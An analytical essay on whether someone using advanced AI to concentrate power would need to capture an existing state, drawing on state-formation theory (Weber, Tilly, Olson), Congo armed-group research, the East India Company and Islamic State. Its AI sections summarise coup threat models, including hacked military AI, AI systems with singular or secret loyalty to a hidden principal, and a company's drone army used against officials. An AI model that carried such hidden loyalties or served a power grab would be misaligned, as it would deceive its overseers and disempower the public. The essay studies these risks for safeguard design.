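# Whether AI-enabled power concentration requires existing state institutions

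## What the question asks

AI-enabled power concentration is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will let one person or a small group decide important matters over the resistance of nearly everyone else. It differs from an AI takeover, in which the AI systems themselves end up in control. The usual candidates are heads of state, military commanders and the executives of AI companies. Writers on the subject disagree about how much such a person would need from an existing government, and whether they would have to take over a state first. In some scenarios, success depends on capturing a state, with its army, ministries and taxes. In others, a company manufactures its own armed force or becomes so rich that governments can no longer refuse it.

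The answer affects where safeguards belong. Constitutional limits on office-holders and strict rules for military AI would cover most of the danger if every route to control ran through a state. If some routes avoid the state, somebody would also have to monitor companies' factories and data centres as closely as the armed forces.

### Power, the state and its apparatus

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even against resistance. They adapt this from the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. Because Weber defines power as a probability, it comes in degrees, and an actor can have a great deal of it without holding any office.

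The standard definition of a state, also from Weber, is an organisation that successfully claims the sole right to use or license force in a territory. A state's apparatus is the staff, equipment, records and routines through which a ruler's orders take effect. A tax office is part of this apparatus, with its clerks, register of taxpayers, computers and routine of sending out yearly bills. The claim to rule can be separated from the apparatus, as when a government in exile still claims to rule after losing all its staff.

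Under Weber's definition, anyone who assembles enough force to push out a government and hold its territory has founded a state, so someone who successfully uses AI to take power may well end up with a state whatever route they take. The dispute is over whether they need an existing state to do it.

Someone using AI to concentrate power might take over a state, build outside it, or bypass it. *Takeover* means gaining command of an existing state's apparatus, by force or by other means. A president takes over if he orders robot soldiers to close the legislature and they obey him rather than the law. *Building* means creating an apparatus of force, revenue or administration that was not part of any state, as when a company turns its factories to making armed drones that answer to its chief executive. *Bypassing* leaves the state in place but unable to decide outcomes. For example, parliament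 might still sit, but one firm pays most of the country's taxes and runs the software in its ministries, and no bill it opposes passes.

Takeover includes coups, in which a small group seizes the government by force or the threat of force, and backsliding, in which a sitting leader gradually removes the checks on his power. State capture, in which private actors shape laws for their own benefit without holding office, is a borderline case between takeover and bypassing.

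Scenarios tend to mix the routes. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a fictional example. A company called Apex AI obtains three of the nine seats on a council that directs all American AI development, and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. In 2032 the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival. The council's economic models predict collapse if he goes ahead, and the proposal fails. Apex bypasses the president without seizing anything, but it does so from inside a body that the government created.

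### Three meanings of "require"

The Apex story shows why a plain yes or no will not do. An actor can require a state in at least three senses.

The actor can need the state as an *instrument* to command, because the soldiers, police files or legal powers that the plan depends on exist nowhere else. It can need the state as a *supplier* of things it uses but does not control, such as enforceable contracts, electricity, and protection from thieves and foreign armies. Or it may have to defeat, deter, deceive or buy off the state as an *opponent* before its control is secure. This last requirement differs from the others because the actor would be better off if the state did not exist, but it still counts because even a plan that needs nothing from a government can fail if the government sends troops.

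A route to power can be independent of the state in one sense and dependent on it in another, as in medieval Europe. In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff writes that feudal lords did not need states to protect their property or exploit the peasantry, because they had their own armed men and a religion that justified rank. But as trade spread in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants needed protection against bandits and petty rulers, and markets needed regulation, so merchants lent kings the money to raise larger armies. After spear-carrying infantry in close formation beat mounted nobles in a series of battles between 1302 and 1315, the nobility also turned to the state, for standing armies that could guard its lands.

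The lords' ambitions had not changed in those years, but changes in military technology had made them need a state. Advanced AI might do the opposite and make private force viable again. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that the need for a state can change.

An AI scenario can be broken down in the same way. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that automates its own research, replaces its employees, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots on a huge scale. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones to neutralise key military and government officials.

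This company never uses the state as an instrument. For most of the story it depends on the state as a supplier, since nobody raises trillions without property rights, courts and a working currency. The state then acts as an opponent, and its attempt to break up the company triggers the attack. In the last line of the scenario, the chief executive proclaims himself acting head of state. He has built his force outside the government but still claims the government's title, presumably because people and institutions already know how to obey whoever holds it.

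### Four sources of power, and how one becomes another

Domhoff takes his history from the sociologist Michael Mann, whose framework helps to identify the state's role. In *The Sources of Social Power*, Mann defines power as the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and traces it to four sources. Ideological power belongs to organisations that supply meaning, shared norms and ritual. Economic power comes from organising how people extract, transform, distribute and consume the products of nature. Military power is organised physical violence. Political power is the regulation of a territory by making rules and settling disputes.

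Most theorists treat military power as part of the state, as Weber's definition does. Domhoff gives four historical reasons for treating the two as separate. The earliest states had little or no military capability. Most later states did not control all the armed forces in the territory they claimed. Some armies made conquests without answering to the state where they lived. Even an army that formally belongs to the state is usually a separate body within it, which is why generals can overthrow civilians. These points count against the idea that only a state can hold serious force, but they don't show that force alone is enough to govern. Domhoff thinks that no network other than the state can provide rules and courts for long.

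One kind of power can turn into another. Economic power can become political power, religious power can be used to raise armies, and armies can conquer governments. Domhoff compares power to energy in physics, which has no single basic form. This comparison may make conversion sound easier than it is. Mann insists that the four sources of power are partly autonomous from each other, so wealth does not automatically bring command of an army. He also argues that no single source can determine the structure of a society, because effective power must combine features that no one source has in full. It must be extensive, reaching many people over large areas; intensive, drawing real commitment from them; authoritative, working by command and conscious obedience; and diffuse, working as markets do, where people feel constrained although nobody has given an order.

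The distinction between authoritative and diffuse power fits the AI routes quite well. Takeover and building aim at authoritative power, in the form of an army or administration that obeys orders, while bypassing relies on diffuse power.

An AI company starts with economic power, and perhaps some ideological power through the assistants that millions of people consult. It has no police, no courts and no right to authorize force. To rule, it would have to use its existing power to gain the powers it lacks. It could do this through a state, for example with a procurement contract, a friendly minister or a seat on a council, or without one, for example by building a drone factory. Each AI route to power can therefore be tested by asking which step, if any, requires an existing state.

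### The premise that the AI routes share

Arguments about AI and power concentration start from the old observation that rulers cannot rule alone. They need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to produce wealth. "Even dictators rely on others," as Forethought puts it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that every dictator needs a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that its members can desert him. Large projects and companies also depend on many people. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that running Amazon takes about 1.5 million.

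People can refuse to do a job, do it slowly or tell a journalist about it. AI labour could remove that check. The systems would first have to become good enough to do the job, which for soldiers and factory workers means robots as well as software. Someone would then have to decide whom they obey. A leader has to win and keep a human subordinate's allegiance, but training could give an AI system a singular loyalty, so that it openly obeys one person or small group above the law or the institution. The effect would grow with the number of systems. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could likely afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy used computation as efficiently as a human brain does.

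Stead and Hobbs distinguish two ways a ruler could become less dependent on other people. They use "unitary leadership" to mean that a ruler could do without the generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who might otherwise remove him, or in a company, the board and senior executives. They use "human redundancy" to mean that ordinary people would lose the bargaining power they had from their labour, spending and military service. These changes need not happen together. For example, a leader who automated his bodyguard and ministries but not the economy would no longer depend on his generals but would still need taxpayers.

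The premise's proponents acknowledge that it is conditional. Forethought expects pressure to make AI systems follow the law and ethical norms, especially in armies and governments, and does not think these systems will be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. 80,000 Hours says that slower feedback in AI research, strong commercial competition, or a larger number of leading companies could keep power spread out.

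Even if AI can replace soldiers and other workers, that does not settle whether concentrating power requires a state. It would be easier to seize an existing state, because a plotter would no longer have to persuade soldiers, and easier to build power outside one, because a private army would no longer have to recruit them. Which becomes easier by more depends on things other than labour, such as land, electricity, chips and recognition by other governments, which would still have to be obtained.

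### Where the main authors stand

Most of the routes to a coup that Forethought describes depend on existing state institutions. It lists four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and three of them (a command structure that favours one leader, hidden loyalties, and hacking) work only if the state's own forces have already deployed such systems. The fourth is to build up new forces quickly and in secret. The factors that the report says make coups more likely divide in the same way. Singular loyalty matters when the loyal systems are inside important institutions. The same is true of secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve its institution while advancing a hidden principal's interests. Exclusive access, where a few people control AI capabilities much stronger than anyone else's, is dangerous even if no army or ministry has automated anything.

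MacAskill and Moorhouse also begin with an automated military being taken over by foreign enemies, by people at the companies that build it, or by politicians already in office. But they allow that a non-state actor could build one from scratch, and that a company at the technological frontier could do it very quickly. That judgement depends on their forecast of an "industrial explosion", a period of very fast AI-driven growth in physical production, so someone who doubts the forecast has much less reason to fear a private army.

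80,000 Hours gives the economic route equal prominence. A small group could seize existing institutions or, by amassing enormous wealth, "render them obsolete". It names three dynamics: power grabs, economic forces, and epistemic interference, meaning the erosion of people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interests. The experts it consulted disagree about which matters most, and it worries mainly about combinations of the three. This makes sense in Mann's terms, since each dynamic begins from a different source of power and could strengthen the others.

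In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recalls that companies have at times been able to "capture the state or adopt quasi-state characteristics", and cites America's Gilded Age and the East India Company. Capture requires a state to work through, while a company with quasi-state characteristics replaces some of what a state does. Amodei concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely hold such capable AI without checks. He has an interest in the matter, though his argument here partly favours limits on his own company.

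All these positions assume that somebody wants power. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of informal research notes, separates deliberate power-seeking from concentration that emerges without anyone planning it, for instance because technology moves faster than election cycles or companies become far more capable than governments. In the emergent case, nobody has a strategy that could require the state, though the state could still lose control.

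These authors disagree about how likely the routes to power without a state are. None of them denies that a state would be useful to a would-be ruler, and Forethought's list and MacAskill and Moorhouse's both include a private army. So far they have argued the point with scenarios and forecasts about systems more capable than those that existed when they wrote.

### How much control counts

The answer also depends on how much power the actor seeks. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if it meets three conditions. First, AI must enable a single actor or small group to *acquire* economic, political, military or ideological power. Second, the actor must use that power to severely *disempower* a majority of people. Third, the result must become structurally *entrenched*, meaning that it reinforces itself and others cannot meaningfully contest or reverse it. This definition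 excludes a billionaire who makes a fortune from AI, which meets at most the first condition, and a dictator who falls after two years, because that rule was not entrenched.

This definition doesn't mention a state, and each of its components could involve one differently. Acquiring power may require little from government beyond the services it supplies, though for AI those services cross borders. Stead and Hobbs report that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Police forces have usually carried out the surveillance and arrests used to disempower a majority, but a firm might disempower one by controlling wages or information. Entrenchment means holding off every later challenger, including other governments.

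That bar is higher than the capture of any one country. As 80,000 Hours points out, no institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government, so a successful power grab in one country could still fall far short. Forethought thinks the gap might be small if that country led in AI, as the United States does now, because very rapid progress there could let it dominate all other powers. On that view, someone trying to rule the world might need to use one state, and would then have all the others as opponents.

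## How rulers build an apparatus where no state exists

Anyone who wants to rule without taking over a state has to build their own apparatus. The founders of the first states had to do this, since there were no states to take over. Sociologists and economists explain it in different ways, but nearly all assume that a ruler's soldiers and officials are people who need food, pay and a reason to stay loyal. Their theories would have different implications if machines could do those people's work.

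### Staff and the means of administration

Weber (1919) argued in *Politics as a Vocation* that continuous rule requires control of a staff that carries out orders and of the material means of administration, such as money, buildings, weapons, vehicles and horses.

A ruler's staff may obey him because they think his authority is legitimate, whether through tradition, their personal devotion to him, or law. They also want material reward and social honour. A vassal held land, a civil servant draws a salary, and a warlord's followers share the loot. Weber thought the fear of losing these rewards was the "final and decisive" basis of the staff's solidarity with the ruler.

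A ruler's position depends heavily on who owns the equipment used to govern and fight. A feudal vassal paid for the courts and administration of his district himself, and he brought his own arms and provisions to war. His lord therefore had to share power with an aristocracy that had its own resources. Lords tried to escape this by governing through slaves, household servants and personal favourites, and by feeding and arming soldiers from their own granaries and armouries. Such people had no property or standing of their own, so they depended completely on the lord.

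The modern state grew out of that second arrangement. Princes gradually took the means of war, finance and administration from everyone who had held them privately. Weber compares this to capitalist firms displacing independent producers, which left workers without tools of their own. In a modern state, no official owns the money he pays out or the weapons he controls. A dismissed general therefore loses his army, unlike a duke who quarrelled with his king.

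While vassals owned the means of rule, nobody could seize them all at once, because those means were scattered among hundreds of castles. Once they were concentrated under a single head, someone could take them all over by replacing that head, instead of building a new apparatus. Weber had just seen this happen in the German revolution of 1918, whose leaders gained control of the state's staff and material goods together.

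Military robots would blur his distinction between staff and equipment, since an armed drone is both soldier and weapon. Someone who owned a fleet of them and controlled their training would not have to secure the troops' loyalty separately. But one party might own the robots while another controls them. A president whose drones need a company's software updates is in some ways closer to a feudal king than to a modern head of state, because he depends on a supplier who could withhold his fighting force.

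### How war produced tax offices and courts

Weber describes what the princes did but says less about why. The historical sociologist Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, argues that they were trying to win wars and had no plan to found national states. He compares them to racketeers, who create a threat and then charge people for reducing it. By that standard many governments are racketeers, because they often cause the wars and repression from which they offer protection.

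Charles Tilly divides the state's use of organised violence into four activities. *War making* is eliminating or neutralising rivals outside the ruler's territory, and *state making* is doing the same to rivals inside it. *Protection* is eliminating or neutralising the enemies of the ruler's clients, such as the merchants and landlords who support him. *Extraction* is acquiring the means for the other three, through plunder, tribute or regular taxes.

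Each activity creates a need for the others. In Tilly's idealised sequence, a great lord fights well enough to dominate a large territory. His wars use up men, food, weapons and transport, so he has to take more from the people who live there. He cannot do that while local lords stand in his way, so he destroys them, buys them off or brings them into his service. He also needs people to collect the money and keep accounts, and police and courts to deal with those who refuse. The people who lend to him or help keep others in line expect protection in return, and they get courts and assemblies where they can claim it. Most of this organisation remains after the war, and the lord can use it to fight a bigger one.

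In 1522 Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris, at 12.5% interest, to fight the emperor Charles V. The national debt reached 300 million francs by 1595 and about 3 billion, or roughly eighteen years of royal revenue, by 1715.

The size of the apparatus depended on how hard the wars were to pay for. Prussia had few people and wanted an army to match those of its larger neighbours, so it built an immense bureaucracy. Holland was rich and commercial, and it raised high taxes with a surprisingly small fiscal staff. On this account, a ruler with a large and convenient source of money can get by with a small government.

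Tilly writes that no monarch ruling more than a small city-state could govern by armed force alone or afford a professional staff that reached down to ordinary citizens. Such monarchs lacked what Mann calls infrastructural power, the capacity to carry out decisions throughout a territory. Before the French Revolution, every European government made up for this lack by ruling through local magnates, who might side with a rebellion.

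Ordinary people could also make themselves hard to rule. When they resisted vigorously, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, which limited what later rulers could do. These bargains depended on rulers needing something from their subjects.

Tilly admits that his essay contains "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". It generalises from Western Europe, especially France after 1600. He also doubts that better cannon in the fifteenth century made large centralised states viable, arguing that effective artillery came too late to have had that effect and that new kinds of fortification soon countered it. Predictions that robot armies will change which kinds of state are viable should likewise account for defenders adapting.

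### When it pays to rule instead of rob

Tilly borrows an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane to show how ruling can be a business. A prince can hold off foreign enemies and keep his subjects in line for 50 million pounds, and he can raise 75 million in taxes for that purpose. He keeps the remaining 25 million, which Lane calls tribute. He gains if he can charge more or spend less on the same control.

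In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Olson (1993) asked why a prince of this kind would govern at all. He got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord who controlled part of China in the 1920s. Feng taxed his people heavily but used his army to suppress bandits, and most of his subjects seem to have preferred him to robbers who came and went.

Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next bandit will take it. People who expect to lose everything produce little, so there is soon not much to steal. If one bandit settles down, keeps the others out and takes only a regular share, his victims have a reason to work and save, and he collects more than he could by looting. Olson calls him a stationary bandit, and thinks that government in large societies normally began this way. He considers a social contract much less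 likely, because in a society of a million people, anyone who helped set up a government would bear the full burden of their own effort but get only about a millionth of the benefit.

The settled bandit still wants as much as he can get. His revenue is the tax rate times what people produce. People produce less as the rate rises, so at some point raising it further loses him money. Olson predicts that a self-interested autocrat will choose the rate that brings in the most revenue.

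A simple formula, which is not Olson's own, illustrates this. Suppose people produce 100 when there is no tax, and output Y falls in a straight line to zero as the tax rate t rises to 100%. Then Y = 100(1 − t), and revenue is 100 × t × (1 − t). The slope of revenue with respect to t is 100(1 − 2t), which is zero when t is one half. The best rate for the ruler is therefore 50%, at which people produce 50, he collects 25, and they keep 25.

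Olson's calculation leaves out the cost of collecting the tax. The same illustration can include this cost if we assume that soldiers and collectors must receive a fixed share of the revenue to stay loyal.

| Tax rate | Output | Revenue | Ruler keeps if staff take 60% | Ruler keeps if staff take 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| 40% | 60 | 24 | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 10 | 20 |
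| 60% | 40 | 24 | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 6.4 | 12.8 |

Suppose a ruler collects 25 in taxes. If his human staff take 60% of that, he keeps 10. If machines cut the cost to 20%, he keeps 20. The tax rate that leaves him with the most is the same in both cases, so his subjects pay as much as before and he keeps the whole saving.

Cheaper staff would also make poorer places worth ruling. Suppose that a territory is worth conquering and holding only if it nets the ruler at least 10 a year. With human staff, the territory would have to be able to produce at least 100 a year if untaxed. With machines, 50 would be enough, because the territory would yield 12.5 in revenue and the machines would cost 2.5.

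Olson gives a historical example of the same logic. He says hunter-gatherers had little reason to conquer their neighbours or keep slaves, because a captive could not find enough food beyond his own needs to make guarding him worthwhile. Farming changed this by increasing what captives could produce, and automated guards would have a similar effect by reducing the resources needed to guard them.

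The theory also explains why a selfish ruler might do some good. If he takes a third of any increase in the country's income, he gains by spending another dollar on roads or public order as long as it raises that income by more than three dollars. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. But the ruler has this incentive only if he expects to stay in power. A dictator who considers only the coming year behaves like a roving bandit again, because he gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year.

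### A test in eastern Congo

These theories are difficult to test on the earliest states because states were the first to compile statistics. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra 2018, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020) instead studies a modern case, the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The central government had lost direct control of large areas there, and armed groups taxed and guarded villages and sometimes judged disputes.

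Some of these groups were well organised. One, the NDC-R, had 2,377 fighters and administrators in September 2017 and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It took a census in each village, collected a monthly poll tax, issued mining permits and punished theft and tax evasion. It had about one fighter or administrator for every sixteen taxpayers. Many of them were presumably there to fight rivals, but the ratio suggests that a small-scale ruler can spend much of his revenue on his own staff.

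To build the dataset, surveyors visited 239 villages with a total of 411 mining sites. They spent a week in each village, trained local "history specialists", interviewed six to eight households in private and compared the accounts. They produced a year-by-year record, based mostly on memory, of which armed group controlled each place, what it taxed and whether it provided security. The main analysis covers 1995 to 2013.

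Sánchez de la Sierra then used two price shocks unrelated to Congolese politics. The first was in coltan, a metal ore found in the region and used in the PlayStation 2. After Sony announced in 2000 that it would release the console in time for Christmas, speculative buying raised the price of a kilogram from $90 to $590, but the boom was over by the end of December. The second was in gold, which rose after 2006 as investors looked for a safe investment. By 2012 its price had reached up to six times its earlier level.

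Coltan is bulky: a miner may dig up to 50 kilograms in a day, and porters carry it out on foot in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so an armed group can block the path, inspect the bags and take a share. Gold is easy to hide because a miner's daily output weighs only 0.1 to 10 grams. An armed group can charge a gold miner for permission to work, but it can't tax what he finds. To get a share of that wealth, it has to go to the villages where miners' families spend it.

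If the stationary-bandit theory is right, a higher coltan price should lead armed groups to settle at the mines, while a higher gold price should bring them to the villages. To test this, Sánchez de la Sierra compared how places with and without each mineral changed as its price moved. He allowed for permanent differences between places and for events that affected the whole region in a given year. He used American prices because armed groups could have influenced local ones.

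At the start of the coltan boom, in 2000, the share of coltan municipalities that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 for gold municipalities. But many of the attackers later settled and collected taxes. The table gives the estimated percentage-point change in the chance of finding each arrangement for a one-unit rise in the logarithm of the price.

| Arrangement | Coltan price | Gold price |
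|---|---|---|
| Armed group has a monopoly of force at the mine | +7 | +5 (not significant) |
| Armed group taxes output leaving the mine | +6 | −4 (not significant) |
| Armed group charges miners for entry | +1 (not significant) | +4 (weakly significant) |
| Armed group provides security at the mine | +6 | +5 (not significant) |
| Armed group has a monopoly of force in the village | +4 (not significant) | +12 |
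| Armed group provides security in the village | +2 (not significant) | +15 |

Sánchez de la Sierra also combines these measures into indices. He reports that doubling the coltan price raised the index at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations, and doubling the gold price raised the index in the villages by 0.33. If he used natural logarithms, as economists usually do, these are the effects of multiplying the price by about 2.7, and doubling it would raise the indices by about 0.11 and 0.23. The effects are modest, but they appear where the theory predicts. The coltan effect was also concentrated near airstrips, from which the ore could reach foreign buyers.

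As gold became more valuable, armed groups introduced taxes on village food markets and set up offices to collect revenue. But as coltan became more valuable, they cut back the fiscal and judicial administrations in the villages attached to the mines. Once a roadblock brought in enough money, they no longer found it worth the effort to govern the people nearby.

There was less support for Olson's claim that people gain from having a stationary bandit. Villages did better under some armed groups than others, as measured by cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people moving in. A welfare index was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a local or regional militia and 0.32 higher under members of the Congolese army. Control by outside groups, many of which drew on foreign ethnic groups, brought no clear gain. A further comparison, based on which villages the armed groups left after a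 2003 peace agreement, also showed a benefit from militias and no robust benefit from outsiders. All these groups had settled and were collecting taxes, so their interest in tax revenue can't be the whole explanation. Sánchez de la Sierra thinks that how much a group cares about the population it rules also matters.

Olson's point about time horizons has better support. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, examines a military operation that stopped rebels in the same region from taxing villages. The rebels turned to plundering people they had previously preferred to tax. An earlier version of the study, *On the Ends of the State*, adds that negotiating with rebels avoided the plunder but damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

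The Congo evidence is limited because villagers had to remember events from many years earlier and the armed groups were small. The groups also started with outside resources, including manufactured rifles and satellite phones, and profited from a world market that other countries' laws kept in order. The NDC-R's tax tokens resembled those of the Belgian colonial state, and it set its business tax to compete with the government's. About a quarter of the episodes of settled control involved members of the national army who were running their own rackets. Many of the militias and rebels knew how to build an apparatus, but after the 2003 agreement they chose to join that army with their old chains of command intact, partly because the uniform gave cover for illegal trade.

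### Consent, rivals and time

The stationary bandit is a simplification, and some of what Olson leaves out bears on whether anyone could repeat the process with AI.

The subjects in Olson's model respond to tax rates but have no view about who ought to rule them. Weber thought that rule could not last unless people accepted the ruler's claim to authority, and Hume and Arendt argued that even force depends on the opinions of those who use it. The Congolese groups seem to have thought that acceptance was worth seeking. Sánchez de la Sierra found that they ran propaganda campaigns in 41% of episodes, held initiation rituals in 29%, and in 17% treated opposing spiritual leaders as witches and hunted them down. In the villages where surveyors asked the question, households called the ruling group legitimate in 75% of cases when it was a village militia, and in 17% when it came from outside. Olson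 could reply that propaganda is just another cost of collecting taxes. That may be true of the ruler's motives, but it means that an armed bandit without local standing faces higher costs than the model allows for.

Olson's bandit also gets his monopoly rather easily. In practice several armed men want the same territory, and much of Tilly's account is about the long and expensive process of getting rid of rivals. Olson discusses rivals mainly to explain democracy. If no leader can defeat the rest, and their followers live too mixed together for anyone to carve out a small kingdom, the leaders may agree to share power, as he thinks happened in England after 1689. If the followers live apart, the same stalemate can produce several small autocracies.

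The process was also slow. Cardinal Richelieu, chief minister to Louis XIII, was declaring a royal monopoly of force in France by the late 1620s, and Tilly says the doctrine took another half-century to become effective. Most attempts failed. Sánchez de la Sierra quotes Tilly's observation that the great majority of the political units competing in Europe in 1500 disappeared over the next few centuries, so theories based on the survivors make building a state look easier than it was.

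The states that survived borrowed money and bought arms from other states, and fought them. By 1648 at the latest, the European powers were meeting after major wars to settle who would rule what. This fits a definition of legitimacy that Tilly borrows, under which an authority is legitimate if other authorities are likely to back up its decisions. In the twentieth century, a government could even neglect its own war making and survive on weapons from the United States or the Soviet Union, so its ruler had built only part of what he relied on.

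### If soldiers and tax collectors could be manufactured

Suppose a company or a wealthy individual could produce machines that fight, guard, keep records and collect money, and that reliably obey their owner. Nothing in the theories requires this owner to get staff from an existing state. Weber's princes took generations to replace vassals with dependent servants, but this owner would start with servants that have no property, honour or salary to lose. The machines could also give the owner the staff that Tilly's kings couldn't afford, enough to reach every household without the help of local magnates.

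He would depend on supplies instead of people. Machines need chips, electricity, repairs and a site, and whoever provides these could bargain with him as a vassal once did. A ruler who made everything himself could avoid this, but he would need an industrial economy before he had an army. The princes Tilly describes had a similar difficulty and solved it by borrowing from merchants.

Olson's model implies that more territories would be worth ruling and that rulers would keep more of what they collected. In the same model, the stationary bandit limits what he takes because people produce less when he takes too much. If most output came from machines he already owned, he could take all of it without reducing it. He would have no selfish reason to protect his subjects, because their productivity would hardly matter to him. The concessions Tilly describes would also become harder to win, because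 people who supply neither taxes nor soldiers have little to withhold.

The Congo results suggest that a ruler who lived off data centres, power stations and robot factories would concentrate on guarding those sites and controlling the roads and cables that serve them. Such assets are bulky and hard to hide, which makes them more like coltan than gold. He might not bother to administer the surrounding population, and his organisation could look more like a fortified company than a government. He would still have to control people who might attack him, but that requires surveillance more than tax offices or courts.

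Automation is less certain to make ruling cheaper overall. In Lane's example, the prince spends 50 million pounds on holding off enemies and keeping order. If automation reduced that to 20 million and nothing else changed, his tribute would rise from 25 million to 55 million. But his enemies could buy machines too, and every side might spend its savings on larger armies. The advantage would be large and lasting only for someone with exclusive access to the technology. If several groups had it, Olson's reasoning about rivals would apply, and the outcome could be a stalemate, shared power or a number of small autocracies.

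The early builders also had an opportunity that hardly exists in rich countries today, because many parties then shared the use of violence and a lord with his own soldiers was not unusual. Someone who assembled a private robot army in a well-governed country would be challenging a government that already monopolizes force, and eliminating armed rivals is what Tilly calls state making. The theories therefore imply that automation would help a private ruler most where the existing state is weak, as in eastern Congo, or where he could finish building before the government understood what he had.

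## Companies, insurgents and gangs that came to govern

The armed groups of eastern Congo were small, and they operated where the government had already lost control. Other organisations that did not begin as states have governed far more people, sometimes inside a state that worked well. The English East India Company ruled much of India, Islamic State insurgents ran Iraq's second-largest city, and drug gangs help keep order in the poorer neighbourhoods of Medellín, Colombia. These organisations relied on existing states to very different degrees.

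### The East India Company

The East India Company began in 1600, when the Crown gave a group of London merchants a monopoly of English trade with Asia. Their charter also let them make laws and punish offenders, as long as the laws did not contradict England's. A further grant in 1661 let the Company raise its own troops, choose their commanders and make peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1669 it received Bombay, which Charles II had acquired in a Portuguese dowry, and from 1677 it was allowed to mint money.

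English rulers granted companies such broad powers because they could not run overseas ventures themselves. Phillips and Sharman (2020) explain in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* that governments of the period lacked the money for long ventures abroad and had little control over agents on the other side of the world. A voyage to Asia took about five months. A company could pool investors' money for long periods and pay for its own ships and forts. Phillips and Sharman call these organisations company-states because merchants and investors owned them for profit, but they also taxed people, tried criminals and waged war.

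The Company drew its authority from India as well as England. It needed the Mughal emperors' permission to trade, and it used that permission against London. The directors told their agents to obtain Mughal grants in the Company's name, not the nation's, so that they could claim jurisdiction in Asia for themselves. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) draws on the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders, and argues that the Company wanted a state of its own long before it had one. In 1689 the directors wrote that revenue must "make us a nation in India".

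The East India Company became a governing power in Bengal. In 1756 the nawab, Bengal's provincial ruler, captured the Company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook the city and won control of Bengal at the battle of Plassey in 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company had built its own army, but the diwani was an existing Mughal office with its own collectors, and at first the Company left most of the work to them.

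The Company also kept a nawab on the throne. Clive told the directors that they would receive all the revenue, but that other Europeans might refuse to pay if the Company ruled openly. Warren Hastings, its governor-general, set up a revenue board and two courts only in the 1770s. He thought that collecting revenue was a job for a state rather than a trading company.

In 1769 Clive told Parliament that the Company had an army of 50,000 men, twenty million subjects and an income of between five and six million a year. He was describing his own conquest and may have exaggerated. Srivastava puts the number of Bengalis the Company began taxing in 1765 at 10 million. Bengal's taxes still gave the Company the means to expand. Over the next three decades it fought Mysore, the Marathas, the Rohillas and the French, and by 1800 its forces were larger than England's. It eventually ruled about a fifth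 of the world's population.

Parliament gained control mainly through the Company's finances. In the late 1760s the government agreed to drop its claim to Bengal's revenue in return for £400,000 a year from the Company. If Clive's figures were right and in pounds, that was 7 or 8% of the revenue. Within three years the Company could no longer pay, because of wars, corruption and the loss of its American tea trade to Dutch smugglers. Lord North, the prime minister, offered a £1.5 million bailout in return for a say in who governed India. In 1773 Parliament resolved that the Company's territory and its military and civil powers belonged to the state. The directors replied that they would rather do without the money than accept such terms, but Parliament passed a law regulating the Company that year. Another act in 1784 put six government commissioners alongside the directors and banned further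 conquest.

These laws took effect slowly. When Parliament demanded Hastings's removal in 1782, the directors agreed, then changed their minds because he was in the middle of a war. He kept starting wars without permission until he left in 1785. The House of Commons impeached him, and the Lords acquitted him after a seven-year trial. The Company stopped trading in 1833. Many of its Indian soldiers mutinied in 1857, and the following year the British government began ruling India directly.

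*Outsourcing Empire*, by Phillips and Sharman, explains that rivalry with France led the Company to militarise, the cost made it dependent on Parliament for funding, and the funding brought oversight, according to a review in the history journal Connections. Srivastava adds that the directors had begun to claim authority over India as their own right rather than a privilege lent by the Crown, and that Parliament would not tolerate a rival sovereign in London.

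The two explanations are compatible. In both, the Company was vulnerable in England, where it had its directors, shareholders, lenders and legal monopoly. Its huge army was on another continent and could not protect them. The owner of a private robot army would have the same weakness if he lived and kept his money in a country he did not control.

### Islamic State in Mosul

Islamic State took over more existing institutions and had much less time to build its own. When it captured Mosul in June 2014, it had no government's permission to rule, but it gained the offices, files and employees that Iraq had used to govern the city. InsideHook's *ISIS Kept Detailed Paper Records of Strategy and Brutality*, a summary of reporting by the New York Times, describes how the group's leaders put experienced bureaucrats to work alongside its fighters. The group kept land records, collected taxes, and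 confiscated land from people it considered nonbelievers to rent it to others. Suicide bombers also filled in forms, and one left instructions for the group to pay $600 to a family in Morocco.

A New York Times reporter recovered more than 15,000 pages of internal ISIS documents. Her report, *The ISIS Files*, uses them to partly explain how the group held so much land for so long after its violence had turned the world against it.

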